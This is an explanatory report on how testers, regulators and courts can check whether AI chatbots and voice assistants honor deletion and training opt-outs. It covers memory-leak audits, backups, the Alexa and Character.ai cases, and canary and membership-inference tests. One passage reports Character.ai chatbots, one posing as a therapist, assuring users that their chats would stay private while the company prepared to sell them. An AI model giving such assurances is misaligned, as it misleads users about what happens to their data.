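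After deletion, ChatGPT still revealed one invented person's ulcerative colitis, approval for an H-1B work visa and estrangement from a parent. CJR reports that in an earlier, informal test in July 2025, Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology also found that chatbots could sometimes bring up memories she had deleted.

### Delay, guessing or failed deletion

A correct answer two days after deletion could mean that the delete button failed, that the company was still processing the deletion, or that the assistant guessed. The audit can't fully distinguish these explanations, but some of its results make one more likely than another.

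Gemini's results are the best evidence that the time since deletion matters. The option to delete its memory was unavailable, so the researchers deleted only its chats, as they had for the previous memory state. Yet this time its rate on specific questions in the ordinary-task condition fell from 10.3% to zero, possibly because Google's systems had finished processing the deletion by the second round. If so, ChatGPT's rate might also have fallen had the researchers waited the 30 days that OpenAI allows itself for deletion.

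Jarin and colleagues describe no control accounts that had never received the details, so it is unclear how many answers the assistants would have guessed correctly. A lucky guess is unlikely for a rare illness, but less so for a country, a first language or a relationship status. Location details were among the most likely to remain after deletion, but an assistant can get a user's rough location from the internet connection. Replika's rate for mental health details was about 69% in one condition and 100% in the other, but a companion chatbot that tends to assume its user has been anxious would often be right without remembering anything.

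Labeling errors alone could produce rates as low as the 0.6% and 0.3% measured for Claude in the ordinary-task condition. The researchers used an AI model, GPT-4.1, to decide whether each answer contained the true detail. It disagreed with human labels on 1% of a sample of 500 answers, and with a sample of that size, its true error rate could be as high as about 2%. Claude's 5% on specific questions in the pasted-text condition is harder to explain by mislabeling.

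Copilot's average of 10.4% combines two very different results. After deletion, its rate on specific questions barely changed in the ordinary-task condition, from 24.8% to 23.8%, but fell from 33.3% to 1.9% in the pasted-text condition, even though deletion should work equally well in both.

Guessing is a poor explanation for the 23.8%, because the same assistant got only 1.9% of answers right in the other condition. Copilot's responses to indirect questions also suggest that some details remained after deletion. The rate at which it withheld details rose from 52% to 93% in the pasted-text condition but stayed at about 73% in the ordinary-task condition. Either the deletion failed there or it was taking more than 48 hours. With only two invented people per condition, one faulty account could have had a large effect on the results.

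The audit is therefore good evidence that deleted details were still available after two days on some products, especially ChatGPT, but much weaker evidence about whether they would have been available after two months. It covers only the June and July 2026 versions, and both Claude's memory and the Copilot app changed in August.

### A better deletion test

The most useful addition would be control accounts that never receive the details. The tester can write two sets of invented details, A and B, randomly give each account one set, and later ask every account about both. Accounts given set A then serve as controls for set B, and vice versa, so the tester can measure how often the assistant guesses details it was never given.

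Testers delete the chats and memories from half of the accounts and keep them in the other half. The second group is necessary because the company might update its model during the test. If the new model refused to discuss health, for example, the number of correct answers would fall even if nobody had deleted anything. Testers would then see the drop in the accounts that kept their memories too.

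The tester asks the questions 2, 31 and 60 days after deletion. The first date matches the audit's timing, the second comes just after the 30-day periods that OpenAI and Microsoft mention, and the third is close to Google's usual two months. The tester should question the assistant on each account on only one of these dates, because an answer that reveals a detail puts it into a new chat, and the assistant could save it again from there. This may also have raised the audit's figures, since one leak could have supplied the answers to later questions.

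The results might look like this for three assistants. The numbers are invented.

| Assistant | Day 2 | Day 31 | Day 60 | Never told | Memory kept, day 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 18% | 3% | 3% | 3% | 58% |
| Y | 18% | 17% | 18% | 3% | 61% |
| Z | 12% | 12% | 11% | 12% | 55% |

After two days, X and Y look equally bad and Z looks only slightly better. By day 60, X has slowly deleted the details, but Y has not. Z's correct answers were guesses all along, so the test found no evidence that its deletion failed.

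The details should be ones that an assistant would plausibly save and that a tester can score without judgment, such as the name of an invented dog. "Has felt stressed at work" is a bad choice because it is true of many people and an answer can partly match it. Anyone who has to judge an answer shouldn't know which group the account belongs to.

The tester also has to clear every place the product might store the details, including custom instructions, uploaded files and connected apps, and save a screenshot of each settings page afterward. The questions must never contain the answer. For example, the tester can ask "Do you remember my dog's name?" but not "Is my dog still called Brindlewick?", because that gives the assistant the name again.

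Testing more accounts matters more than testing more details, because a deletion that fails may fail for everything in an account, as it perhaps did with Copilot. If none of 20 accounts reveals a deleted detail, deletion could still be failing for up to about 14% of accounts. Getting that limit below 5% requires 59 accounts with no leaks. With 20 accounts in each group on each date, the test needs 120 accounts per assistant, which is a lot of work when companies detect bots and limit daily messages.

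Someone with only a few accounts can still catch a clear failure. If an assistant produces the dog's name 60 days after deletion but never does so in the control accounts, a lucky guess or an ordinary deletion delay is unlikely to explain it.

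## Checking retention and deletion on the provider's servers

A deleted chat disappears from the history page almost immediately, but erasing it from the provider's servers can take months. An outsider can sometimes prove that a provider kept data, but proof that it erased everything has to come from the provider's own records.

### What deletion involves

A provider often begins with a soft delete, which marks a record as deleted without erasing it. The chat about the numb hand gets a deletion date in the database, and the app stops displaying it. The provider can still restore the text if the user deleted it by mistake.

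Later, a background program removes the live copies, the ones the provider's systems still use. There are usually several, because providers copy their databases to more than one data center and keep further copies in search indexes and temporary stores. If an engineer sets up a new database and forgets to add it to the program's list, the program will skip it without reporting an error.

Derived data is easier to miss because it may not resemble the original. A voice recording produces a transcript, and a chat may produce a title, a safety score and a memory. The program can find these only if each is still linked to the original or to the account. Contractors may also hold copies, for example to label conversations for training, and the provider has to ask them to erase those copies.

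Deleted data usually stays in backups after it has gone from the live database. Providers rarely edit backups, since a backup that staff can alter offers less protection against mistakes and ransomware, so the data remains until each backup expires on schedule. Suppose a provider backs up its database every night, keeps each backup for 90 days, and removes live copies of a deleted chat 30 days after the user's deletion request. The last backup containing the chat dates from day 29 and expires on day 119, so the chat survives for almost four months even though no backup is kept for more than 90 days. If the provider restores one of those backups after a crash, the chat will return to the live database unless someone reapplies the recent deletions.

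A provider can shorten the wait for deletion by encrypting each user's data with a separate key and then destroying the key. Every copy that depends on the key, including those in backups, becomes unreadable at once. This doesn't help with a transcript that another team stored without that encryption.

### What a user can find out

A deleted chat disappears from the history page whether the provider has erased it completely or only hidden it (a soft delete). Checking on a second device doesn't help, because both devices read from the same servers. The history page is informative only if a deleted chat reappears, which would mean it had not been erased.

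A formal data-access request may reveal more than an app's "export" button, which gives users whatever the company has chosen to include. Under EU and UK law, people can ask a company for a copy of the personal data it holds about them, and the company normally has a month to answer. They can also ask who received the data and how long the company will keep it. California and some other US states grant similar rights.

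To test deletion this way, the tester puts a different canary in each of two chats and makes a first request to confirm that the response includes chats. The tester then deletes one chat, waits until the company's stated period has passed, and makes a second request. The other chat serves as a control. If the deleted canary appears in the second response, the company kept it past its own deadline, which only a stated exception or a legal duty could excuse. The tester keeps the account open throughout because the company has to verify who is asking.

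If the deleted canary doesn't turn up, the company may have erased it or may not have looked in the right place. Companies often answer requests by searching a list of databases for the account, and a database missing from the deletion program's list could easily be missing from the search list too. The search will also miss copies that the company has disconnected from the account, as Google does with chats that reviewers have seen. It may not cover backups either. The written answers about recipients and retention periods are still useful because they give the tester specific statements to hold the company to.

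### Alexa's transcripts and location data

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Relief* (2023) alleges that for years Alexa users didn't know Amazon had kept part of what they deleted. The department sued on 31 May 2023 on behalf of the FTC. Amazon settled and denied breaking the law, so no court tested the allegations.

Alexa stored each spoken request as an audio file and a text transcript. Amazon told users that they could view, hear and delete their recordings at any time, one by one or all at once. Until mid-2019, the delete button allegedly removed only the audio. The play button and the text disappeared from the user's screen, but Amazon kept the transcript in "residual data stores", where it could still be used to improve products.

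Amazon also kept transcripts of children's recordings that parents had deleted. The FTC says that Amazon stored these transcripts with identifiers linked to the child's account. More than 800,000 children under 13 had their own Alexa profiles. Amazon used children's recordings and transcripts to refine its speech recognition and language processing, and they were valuable for this because children speak differently from adults.

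The department also alleged that 30,000 Amazon employees had access to users' voice recordings between August 2018 and September 2019, and that about half of those employees had no business need for it.

Amazon repeatedly failed to fix a fault in how it deleted location data. Users of the Alexa app could ask Amazon to delete their location history, but copies often remained in secondary storage that the requests didn't reach. Employees regularly used those copies to improve Alexa. Amazon discovered the problem in February 2018, recorded it as corrected that October, found in April 2019 that it wasn't, and took corrective action in September 2019. It found further deletion errors that same month, twice in 2020, in February 2021 and in early 2022. When the department sued, Amazon had still not told users that it had kept location data they tried to delete.

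The transcript problem looks more like a false statement than a fault, because the department described keeping transcripts as Amazon's practice. The location problem began as a fault, but Amazon knew about it for roughly 13 of the 19 months before the corrective action in September 2019. A company that knows deletion is failing and still tells users they can delete their data is also making a false statement, and the department charged Amazon with deception over the location data.

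Users had almost no chance of discovering either problem. FTC investigators could discover them because the agency can issue a civil investigative demand, which legally requires a company to produce documents and answer questions. Amazon received its first demand in this case in about July 2019. Two months later, it introduced automatic deletion after 3 or 18 months and took its corrective action on location data. The timing suggests that the investigation sped up the changes, but doesn't prove it.

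The settlement required Amazon to pay a $25 million penalty, less than an hour of its revenue, but the other terms probably matter more. According to the FTC, Amazon had to delete inactive child accounts and certain voice and location data. It may not create or improve any product with voice or location data users have asked it to delete, and it may not misrepresent its privacy practices for such data. Amazon also had to notify users of the case, explain its retention and deletion practices to them, and set up a privacy program for location data. The U.S. Department of Justice later announced that the court had entered the order, which made these duties binding.

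Amazon said that it disagreed with the FTC's claims and was settling to put the matter behind it. It said that it had consulted the FTC before launching Alexa for children, and that parents could easily delete both recordings and transcripts. It planned to remove child profiles inactive for more than 18 months unless parents chose to keep them. Amazon also said that it continuously audits its deletion controls. That may well be true, since Amazon itself found the location errors each time, but its repairs evidently did not always work.

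### The order to keep deleted ChatGPT conversations

A court can also require a company to keep what users delete. The New York Times and other publishers had sued OpenAI over the use of their articles, and they wanted ChatGPT's answers as possible evidence. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete, even if a user had asked for the deletion or a privacy law required it.

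The order covered conversations on the Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans, including temporary chats. It also covered data from developers who used OpenAI's models in their own software, unless OpenAI had agreed not to store their data. Customers on the Enterprise and Edu plans were exempt.

Deleted chats still disappeared from the screen, but the legal order prevented OpenAI from erasing them within 30 days. The company fought the order and explained it publicly in early June. For about three weeks before that, users had little reason to doubt the 30-day promise. Because OpenAI was legally required to break the promise, the breach isn't evidence that the company lied or that its delete button was faulty.

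When the duty to preserve new data ended that September, OpenAI returned to its 30-day deletion schedule. It said it was storing the data it still held from April to September in a separate system, for legal purposes only, and only a small legal and security team had access. The data probably goes back to April because chats that users deleted that month were still within the 30-day period when the order arrived. Users can't tell from their accounts whether OpenAI has since erased this data.

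Anyone who finds that a provider has kept deleted data should check whether a court ordered it to before reporting a malfunction. The provider may disclose such an order in its answer to an access request.

### The sale of Character.ai

Conversations that a company keeps may pass to another company. The chatbot company Character.ai filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 and offered substantially all its assets for sale or license, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026).

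Character.AI's chatbots had assured users that their conversations would stay private. *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (Smalley, 2026) describes a court filing by the US Trustee's office, the part of the Justice Department that oversees bankruptcies. The office quoted a chatbot that promised not to share anything "unless you give the okay". *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* (Jones, 2026) reports that a character posing as a therapist told testers from two consumer groups, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me."

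Character.ai's privacy policy allowed it to transfer personal information if the business was sold, but also contained the sentence "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration". The trustee's office called the policy "ambiguous" and noted that the company had updated it on 1 July while looking for a buyer. The office asked the company to document the earlier versions and how it had told users about the changes. The date of the update could matter because US bankruptcy law puts extra limits on a sale if the policy in force at the time of filing prohibits transferring personal data.

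A chatbot's assurance is poor evidence of what a company does with data. A model playing a therapist produces what a therapist might say, whether or not the company can honor it. Users may still have reasonably believed the assurance, and a court could decide that it misled them.

Nguyen (2026) reports in *Keeping Kids Safe* that the trustee's office and a group of states urged the court to appoint a consumer privacy ombudsman, an independent expert who advises it on the sale, and the court ordered the appointment. The states had also proposed nine conditions for handling user data, but the company's draft contract left them all out, according to Rijo (2026) in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*.

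Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, a company formed the day before Character.ai selected it, made the first bid for the platform, at $10 million. The attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia objected. The sale covered the chats of more than 21 million US accounts, including 2.1 million registered to minors, along with IP addresses and the risk scores of users Character.ai had flagged. Under the proposed terms, the buyer could have resold the data and would not have had to follow the existing privacy policy or honor deletion requests, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026).

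Character.ai reported on 2 December that Smirks and Pangs had won the auction with a bid of more than $32 million (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). Chat histories will go to the buyer with the platform, but the accounts and data of users under 18 will not. The sale still needs approval from the court, which scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December. Character.ai expects to complete the sale around the end of the month.

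Character.ai says it isn't selling user data to a data buyer, because Smirks and Pangs will run the service and users will keep access to their chats. The distinction is fair, but it doesn't address the states' objection about what the buyer may do with the chats later. The announcement describes the buyer as committed to high privacy standards, which is much weaker protection than a term in the contract or the court's order.

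Leaving out minors' accounts also depends on knowing who is a minor. A 14-year-old who registered as an adult might not be counted as a minor. Hong (2026) reports in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* that the states had objected to selling any chats that users wrote as minors. Some of those users will have turned 18 since.

Bradbury (2026) points out in *Private chats could be part of this AI company's bankruptcy sale* that users can still delete their accounts before the sale. But the buyer could still receive their chats if deletion is incomplete when the sale closes, for example because Character.ai has only marked the account as deleted, or if the company hands over old backups.

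### Records that would prove deletion

Companies may already have some of the necessary records. Jones reports that Character.ai told its proposed buyer that it had records of where each model's training data came from and which consents applied. A regulator, court or auditor checking deletion should ask for at least these four:

| Record | What it should contain | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
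| Data map | Every database, index, backup and contractor that receives user data, with a retention period for each | It may omit a system that everyone forgot |
| Deletion logs | The time at which each system removed its copy, with any failures, exceptions and legal holds | A system may log success after only marking the record |
| Sampled restores | The results of restoring backups on an isolated machine and searching them for deleted test chats | A search by account misses copies with no link to one |
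| Contractor certificates | What each contractor erased and when, including its own backups | They are only the contractor's word until someone checks |

The data map comes first because an investigator can't check a system they don't know about. They can compare the map with the provider's storage bills, or ask the product teams where they get their data. Asking the teams would probably have exposed the Alexa location problem, since employees regularly worked with the copies that deletion requests didn't reach.

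To test restores from backup, the auditor plants canaries (unique, searchable strings) in test chats, then deletes the chats. A search of a backup made before the deletion should find the canaries, which confirms that the search works. The provider should be unable to restore that backup after its expiry date. The auditor should also watch the provider restore a recent backup and check that the deleted chats don't return to the live service.

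The auditor should also check deletion logs against a random sample of requests. If the auditor traces 300 requests through every system on the map and finds no surviving copies, the true failure rate is probably below 1%. But a fault may affect only one database or one version of an app, so the auditor should sample each separately. The auditor should also repeat the check after every repair. Amazon believed for six months that it had fixed the location fault, and searching its secondary storage for a few deleted test records would probably have shown that it hadn't.

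## Testing a training opt-out

A training opt-out is the hardest of these settings to test. Deletion records can't show whether a company used a chat for training before erasing it, so an outside tester has to work out whether a chat typed months ago slightly changed a model that also learned from trillions of other words.

### Why a chat leaves so little trace

Months may pass between a chat and the training run that uses it. In the meantime, the company may remove duplicates, nonsense and personal details, take a sample of what remains, and mix it with text from other sources. If a tester finds no trace of an opted-out chat in the next model, the opt-out may have worked, or the company may have discarded the chat for another reason.

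Even a text that reaches the training data changes the model very little. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on OLMo 2 1B, an open model whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes the training data and their order. They prepared 7,814 pairs of similar documents and chose one at random from each pair. They re-ran a late stage of the training with the chosen documents inserted and compared the result with the institute's own model, which had not been trained on them at that stage.

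A language model gives a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Training once on a document new to the model raised the probability of each of its tokens by about 2% on average, compared with the documents left out. The chosen document gained more than its partner in 85% of pairs, but the gains varied so much that the researchers could rarely identify a particular document. Documents inserted early kept at most about a fifth of their initial gain by the end of the stage. After the later training that turned the model into a chat assistant, 89% of the average effect remained.

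### Membership inference

Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, introduced membership inference as a way to tell whether a model had trained on a given record. For a language model, the simplest test statistic is the average log-probability of the text's tokens, each predicted from the tokens before it:

T = (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ) / n

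A high score suggests that the model was trained on the text, but a cliché scores highly in any model. Stronger tests therefore subtract the score the same text gets from a reference model, ideally one that is almost identical but wasn't trained on the text.

The tester then chooses a threshold and treats any text that scores above it as training data. The result means little unless the tester knows the false-positive rate, which is the share of unseen texts that also score above the threshold. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of unseen documents, the main test used by Banaei and colleagues detected only 3.8% of the inserted ones, even with the best possible reference model. If one in 500 of the documents screened had been in the training data, more than 99% of the flagged documents would be false alarms.

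Researchers often summarize a test by its AUC, the probability that it scores a random training text above a random unseen one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. The main test had an AUC of 0.767, while tests without a reference model scored between about 0.52 and 0.57. Someone testing ChatGPT or Claude has to work without a reference model, because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic publishes a near-identical model that never saw the chats being tested.

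### Why some early successes were misleading

In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) found that the available tests for whether a text was in a model's training data barely beat guessing in most settings. They attributed this to models being trained on enormous datasets for only a few passes, and to the blurry boundary between text that was in the training data and text that wasn't.

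Other researchers had reported much better results, but some of their benchmarks compared old texts with new ones. One benchmark, WikiMIA, used Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as training texts and articles from after the start of 2023 as unseen ones. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a simple word-counting program identified 94.7% of the training articles, with 5% false positives, without using the model. It did this by telling old articles from new ones, which isn't evidence of what the model was trained on.

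Wang and colleagues avoided the problem by using models with a public, shuffled training order. The text used before a given point in training differs only by chance from the text used afterward. On five sizes of Pythia, a family of open models, six published tests had AUCs between 0.487 and 0.513, and none was detectably better than guessing.

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, object to the whole approach for commercial models. To know the false-positive rate, a tester would need a version of the model trained without the text, which an outsider can't produce. Inventing an alternative text for comparison doesn't necessarily help. A model trained without the Harry Potter books would still assign a higher probability to "Harry Potter" than to a made-up hero's name, because so many other people have written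 about him.

They accept three kinds of evidence instead: long passages that the model reproduces word for word, hidden statistical watermarks in the text, and random canaries. For a canary, the tester draws one text at random from N candidates and releases only that one. If the model wasn't trained on it, the released text is no more likely than the others to rank highly, so the chance that it ranks among the model's top k candidates is at most k/N. If a canary ranks in the top 10 of 1,000, for example, the false-positive rate is at most 1%. The tester doesn't need to know anything about the rest of the training data, as long as the canary hasn't influenced other texts in it.

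### A canary experiment

In the simplest version, the tester invents a fact with two possible endings, for example that the Quillmarsh chess club meets in a bakery or in a boathouse, and tosses a coin to choose one. The chosen version is the canary, and the other is its twin, which the tester keeps offline. The tester prepares 400 pairs, then types 200 of the canaries into chats on accounts with the training opt-out on and the other 200 into chats on accounts that allow training.

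The opted-in accounts show whether the test can detect training at all. Both groups should therefore have the same kinds of account and chat, and the tester should type the canaries into both during the same weeks. The tester shouldn't rate any answers, because ratings can override an opt-out.

After the company releases a new model, the tester shows it each canary beside its twin, in random order, and asks which is true. The tester should use new accounts with memory and web search off, since otherwise the assistant could look up the answer without having learned it in training. If the model refuses to guess, the tester picks its answer for that pair with another coin toss.

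A model that never trained on the canaries should choose correctly in about half the pairs. For 200 pairs, the expected score is 100 and the standard deviation is √(200 × ½ × ½), or about 7.1. The chance of scoring 117 or more by luck is about 1%. This is true even if the model tends to pick the version that mentions a bakery, because the canary in each pair was chosen by coin flip.

The results might look like this. The numbers are invented.

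| Opted-out canaries correct | Opted-in canaries correct | What the result means |
|---|---|---|
| 138 of 200 | 141 of 200 | Strong evidence of training on opted-out chats |
| 103 of 200 | 141 of 200 | The test can detect training and found no sign of it in opted-out chats |
| 98 of 200 | 102 of 200 | The test had no power, so it neither confirms nor refutes the opt-out |
| 124 of 200 | 101 of 200 | Possible training on opted-out chats, but the tester should look for a leak and repeat the test |

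A score of 138 would occur by chance less than once in a million tests, but it wouldn't show why the company trained on the chats. The opt-out might have had a fault, the company might have made a false statement about it, or the tester might have missed an exception.

The second row is evidence that the opt-out works, but it doesn't prove that it always does. The company could have trained on roughly a third of the opted-out canaries and still gotten those scores.

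The tester should choose the threshold, questions and models in advance. Someone who tries five models at the 1% level has about a 5% chance of at least one false alarm. Asking the questions also sends both twins in each pair to the company, so testing a later model properly requires new pairs.

### How much power the test has

Statistical power is the probability that a test detects a real effect. Here it depends on how often a model trained on a canary would choose it over the twin. That rate is roughly the AUC, so the OLMo results give an idea of what to expect. The last two columns are for a test at the 1% significance level.

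| Correct choices if the model trained on the canaries | Similar result on OLMo | Chance of scoring 117 or more | Pairs needed for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | Simplest score, no reference model | 4% | About 6,300 |
| 57% | Best score, no reference model | 36% | About 510 |
| 77% | Best possible reference model | Almost 100% | About 30 |

An outsider's test would probably be closer to the first two rows, and the figures assume that every canary reaches the training data. For a large commercial model, both groups in the 200-pair experiment would therefore most likely score near 100. If a company reported only the opted-out group's score of 98, the setting would appear to have passed the test.

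Repeating each canary in several chats should make it easier to detect. When Banaei and colleagues inserted research papers more than once, the average effect grew almost in proportion to the number of copies. At a 1% false-positive rate, they detected 6% of papers inserted once, 41% of those inserted four times and 79% of those inserted eight times. But a company that removes duplicates could undo this advantage, so the tester should put the same fact into differently worded chats.

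A canary made of a random string is easy to recognize but also easy for a filter to discard, and on OLMo the scores for random tokens were unstable. As a compromise, the 2026 experiments in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* used the openings of real texts with endings written by a language model, and kept only endings within a set range of improbability.

A successful canary test also doesn't measure how much the model memorizes from ordinary chats. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) reports that adding more canaries can sharply increase how much a model memorizes, which makes it hard to draw conclusions about real data.

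### Stronger tests in 2025 and 2026

Newer tests have done better, usually by using more information than a chatbot's customers have. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025), Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues trained more than 4,000 reference models to find out whether the earlier tests had been too weak. Their test clearly beat guessing, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 under typical training conditions. It passed 0.7 when a small model was trained on half as much text in two passes.

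Puerto, Gubri and colleagues argued in *Scaling Up Membership Inference* (2024) that membership inference works on large models only when the tester combines evidence from several documents. On OLMo, 13 matched pairs were enough for 80% power at the 5% level with the best possible reference model, but 87 were needed when the reference was an earlier published version of the model. Matching is essential because a model also gets better at predicting texts that resemble its training data. When Banaei and colleagues compared research papers they had never inserted with posts from a question-and-answer site, the test wrongly classed collections of 13 papers as training data more than 99.9% of the time.

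Tests also work better on fine-tuning, in which a company trains an existing model further on a smaller set of texts, which could include chats. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models* (Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski, 2026) looks at the tokens that a fine-tuned model predicted wrongly and checks whether fine-tuning still made the right ones more probable. On GPT-2, a small older model, this method identified 66.3% of training texts from one dataset at a 1% false-positive rate, compared with 17.5% for the best earlier method.

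On another dataset, fine-tuning GPT-2 with LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights, lowered the detection rate from 82.6% to 1.5%. An outsider usually doesn't know which fine-tuning method a company used. The test also requires the model's token probabilities and a copy of the model from before fine-tuning.

Many commercial services don't reveal token probabilities, so in *Uncovering the Tells*, Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues (2026) built a test that needs only the model's text output. They asked a model to continue a document, then asked again after showing it similar documents. The extra context tends to improve predictions of unseen text but can disrupt recall of memorized text. On 11 open models, the test separated training datasets from unseen ones with an average AUC of 0.95, although the unseen datasets were newer, which may have made the task easier.

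The same test gave unclear results on five commercial-scale models. Two versions of DeepSeek and one of Kimi scored about the same on texts they had probably seen as on recent ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 usually replied as an assistant instead of continuing the document, so their scores were unreliable. Lau and colleagues also warn that forcing a model to answer multiple-choice questions can hide what it has memorized, which is a weakness of the canary experiment above. If a service does reveal token probabilities, the tester should compare the probabilities of the two versions directly.

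### Training on ratings

Companies also train models by reinforcement learning, which teaches a model to produce answers that score well. The scores often come from a second model trained on people's ratings. This training changes how the model behaves more than what it knows. In *Behavioral Canaries*, Chen, Yuan and Kairouz (2026) found that ordinary text canaries were only slightly better than chance at detecting whether data had been used in this kind of training, with an AUC of 0.54.

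The three Google researchers instead put a rare marker in some documents and gave better ratings to answers about those documents when the answers contained an odd pattern, such as a signature in capital letters. If a company trained on the documents, the marker should later make the model slightly more likely to produce the pattern. In 100 simulated training runs on one dataset, half of which broke the rule against using documents, the test caught 67% of the violations with a 10% false-positive rate.

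The planted examples made up 1% of the training data, and the signal collapsed when their share was below 0.1%. A determined auditor might reach 1% of a set of 31,000 examples by planting about 310, but probably not 1% of the chats from a service with a billion users. On ChatGPT and Grok, where ratings override an opt-out, the test would also detect training that the companies' terms allow. The test is better suited to business services that promise never to train on customers' documents.

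### Claims about LinkedIn and Gmail

Public disputes over training have tended to depend on what companies say about their own systems. In August 2024, LinkedIn introduced a setting that let users opt out of AI training, which was on by default, according to Tech Monitor. In January 2025, Alessandro De La Torre sued, alleging that LinkedIn had broken a promise to its customers by sharing their private messages with other companies for AI training. He also said in the complaint that the new setting wouldn't affect training already done.

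Insurance Journal (2025) reported that De La Torre dropped the case without prejudice nine days later. LinkedIn had denied the allegations from the start. Tech Monitor reports that the plaintiff's lawyer, Eli Wade-Scott, acknowledged that LinkedIn had provided evidence that it hadn't trained on private messages. An opponent's acknowledgment is better evidence than a press statement, but no court examined the material. The case also left the other complaint unresolved, since an opt-out offered after training begins can't help with data already used.

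In November 2025, viral posts claimed that Google had automatically opted Gmail users into AI training through Gmail's "smart features". The security company Malwarebytes repeated the claim, then corrected its article and called the episode "a perfect storm of misunderstanding", according to Samaa TV. On 21 November, Google replied that it hadn't changed anyone's settings, that smart features had existed for years, and that it didn't use Gmail content to train its Gemini model. 9to5Google accepted the denial, and there is no sign that anyone tested it.

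The reports were wrong about the setting, which controls features such as suggested replies. If Google's statement is accurate, users who turned smart features off to prevent training lost those features without gaining any protection from training. Reading the setting's description would have revealed the mistake faster than any experiment.

Samaa TV reports that Google's policy differs for emails the user asks Gemini to open, so a canary test of Google's wider promise would need to use other emails. Google also says that it trains on nobody's Gmail, so the test would have no opted-in group for comparison. As a substitute, the tester could plant the second set of canaries in Gemini chats with "Keep activity" on. If the test detected the chat canaries in the model but not the email canaries, the result would support Google's claim, though less strongly than a comparison within Gmail, because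 Google may process emails and chats differently.

### Deleting a model that used the data

A regulator can require a company to give up a model as well as the data. The FTC alleged that Everalbum, the maker of the photo storage app Ever, told users it wouldn't apply face recognition to their photos unless they turned the feature on. According to the FTC, the company turned it on automatically for all mobile users outside three US states and the European Union, and gave them no way to turn it off. Everalbum also allegedly combined faces from users' photos with public images to develop face-recognition services, according to JD Supra. It allegedly kept the photos of people who had deactivated their accounts, despite promising to delete them.

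Everalbum settled in January 2021, so no court tested the allegations. The settlement required it to delete those photos and the models and algorithms it had developed from users' uploads. In a statement quoted by the World Privacy Forum, Rohit Chopra, then an FTC commissioner, wrote that the order made Everalbum "forfeit the fruits of its deception". He noted that the commission had previously let companies keep such technology. The FTC made the order final on 6 May 2021.

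Deleting a whole model removes the need to work out which weights hold whose data. Deletion is a much harsher remedy for a large chatbot than for a face-recognition system, because it also discards everything the chatbot learned from books, websites and users who agreed to training. It must also cover copies and later models built from the first one, or the company keeps part of the benefit.

### Unlearning and how to check it

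Retraining a model without certain texts can take as much computation as the original training. Unlearning instead adjusts the trained model's weights, for example by training it to give the unwanted text a lower probability while also training it on other text to preserve its abilities. The adjusted model may stop repeating the unwanted text but still retain traces of it.

Researchers use membership inference to check whether unlearning worked, but the test can show that a text was removed only if it could detect that text beforehand. Tests without a reference model would therefore be of little use for most single chats. The check needs texts that the test clearly detected before unlearning, such as the canaries that scored 138 in the invented example.

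If those canaries scored 101 after unlearning, the test would no longer detect them, although a stronger test might. A score of 70 would suggest that the model still encoded the right answers and had learned to avoid them, because a model with no trace of the canaries would score 83 or less only about 1% of the time. A score near 100 is therefore better evidence of successful unlearning than a much lower one.

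Ordinary chats are harder to use for this check. In Banaei and colleagues' work on OLMo, research papers they never inserted became about 4% more probable per token because the model had trained on similar papers. Inserting a paper had a smaller additional effect. Likewise, a model could still predict a removed chat about a numb hand well because it had trained on other people's chats about numb hands.

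The company can run a better check by training two small models, one with the texts and one without. It then applies its unlearning method to the model trained with them and compares the two. Success on a small model doesn't guarantee success on a large one. An auditor should also repeat the canary test on the company's next model, because the company may have removed the chats from the current model's weights but left them in the data it uses to train the next one.

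## Proving a mismatch to a regulator or court

Evidence that a setting failed doesn't by itself prove that a company broke the law. A regulator or court also has to decide what the setting promised, how users would have understood it and, under some laws, what the company knew. In 2025 Google lost a trial over one of its privacy switches, even though nobody had to show that the switch malfunctioned.

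### What each law requires

| Legal route | What the case must show | Whose understanding counts | Intent | Who has to prove it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception under US consumer law | A statement or omission likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices | A reasonable consumer | Not required | The regulator |
| Privacy torts in California | A reasonable expectation of privacy and a highly offensive intrusion | A reasonable user | Required for "intrusion upon seclusion" | The users, though the company has to prove consent |
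| California's opt-out rules | The business kept selling or sharing personal information after an opt-out | Usually nobody's, since the test is whether the business obeyed | Not required, but raises the maximum penalty | The regulator |
| EU data protection law | Unclear information, no consent or other legal basis, or a failure to erase data | The people the information is meant for | Not required for a finding, but a fine needs intent or negligence | The company has to show that it complied |

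The FTC enforces the federal law on deception, and states have similar laws. Intent isn't required, so a false promise can be deceptive even if it results from a bug the company hadn't noticed. The promise can also be implied, so a regulator could argue that by labeling a button "private", the company promised more than it did on its help page.

Users can't sue under the federal law, and state law may require more of them than of a regulator. *Google Secures Summary Judgment in Apps Class Action* (2026), published by Google's lawyers at Cooley, describes a case unrelated to privacy in which a misrepresentation claim failed because the plaintiff hadn't shown that he relied on Google's statements. Anyone who might sue over a setting should therefore be able to show which wording they read before choosing it.

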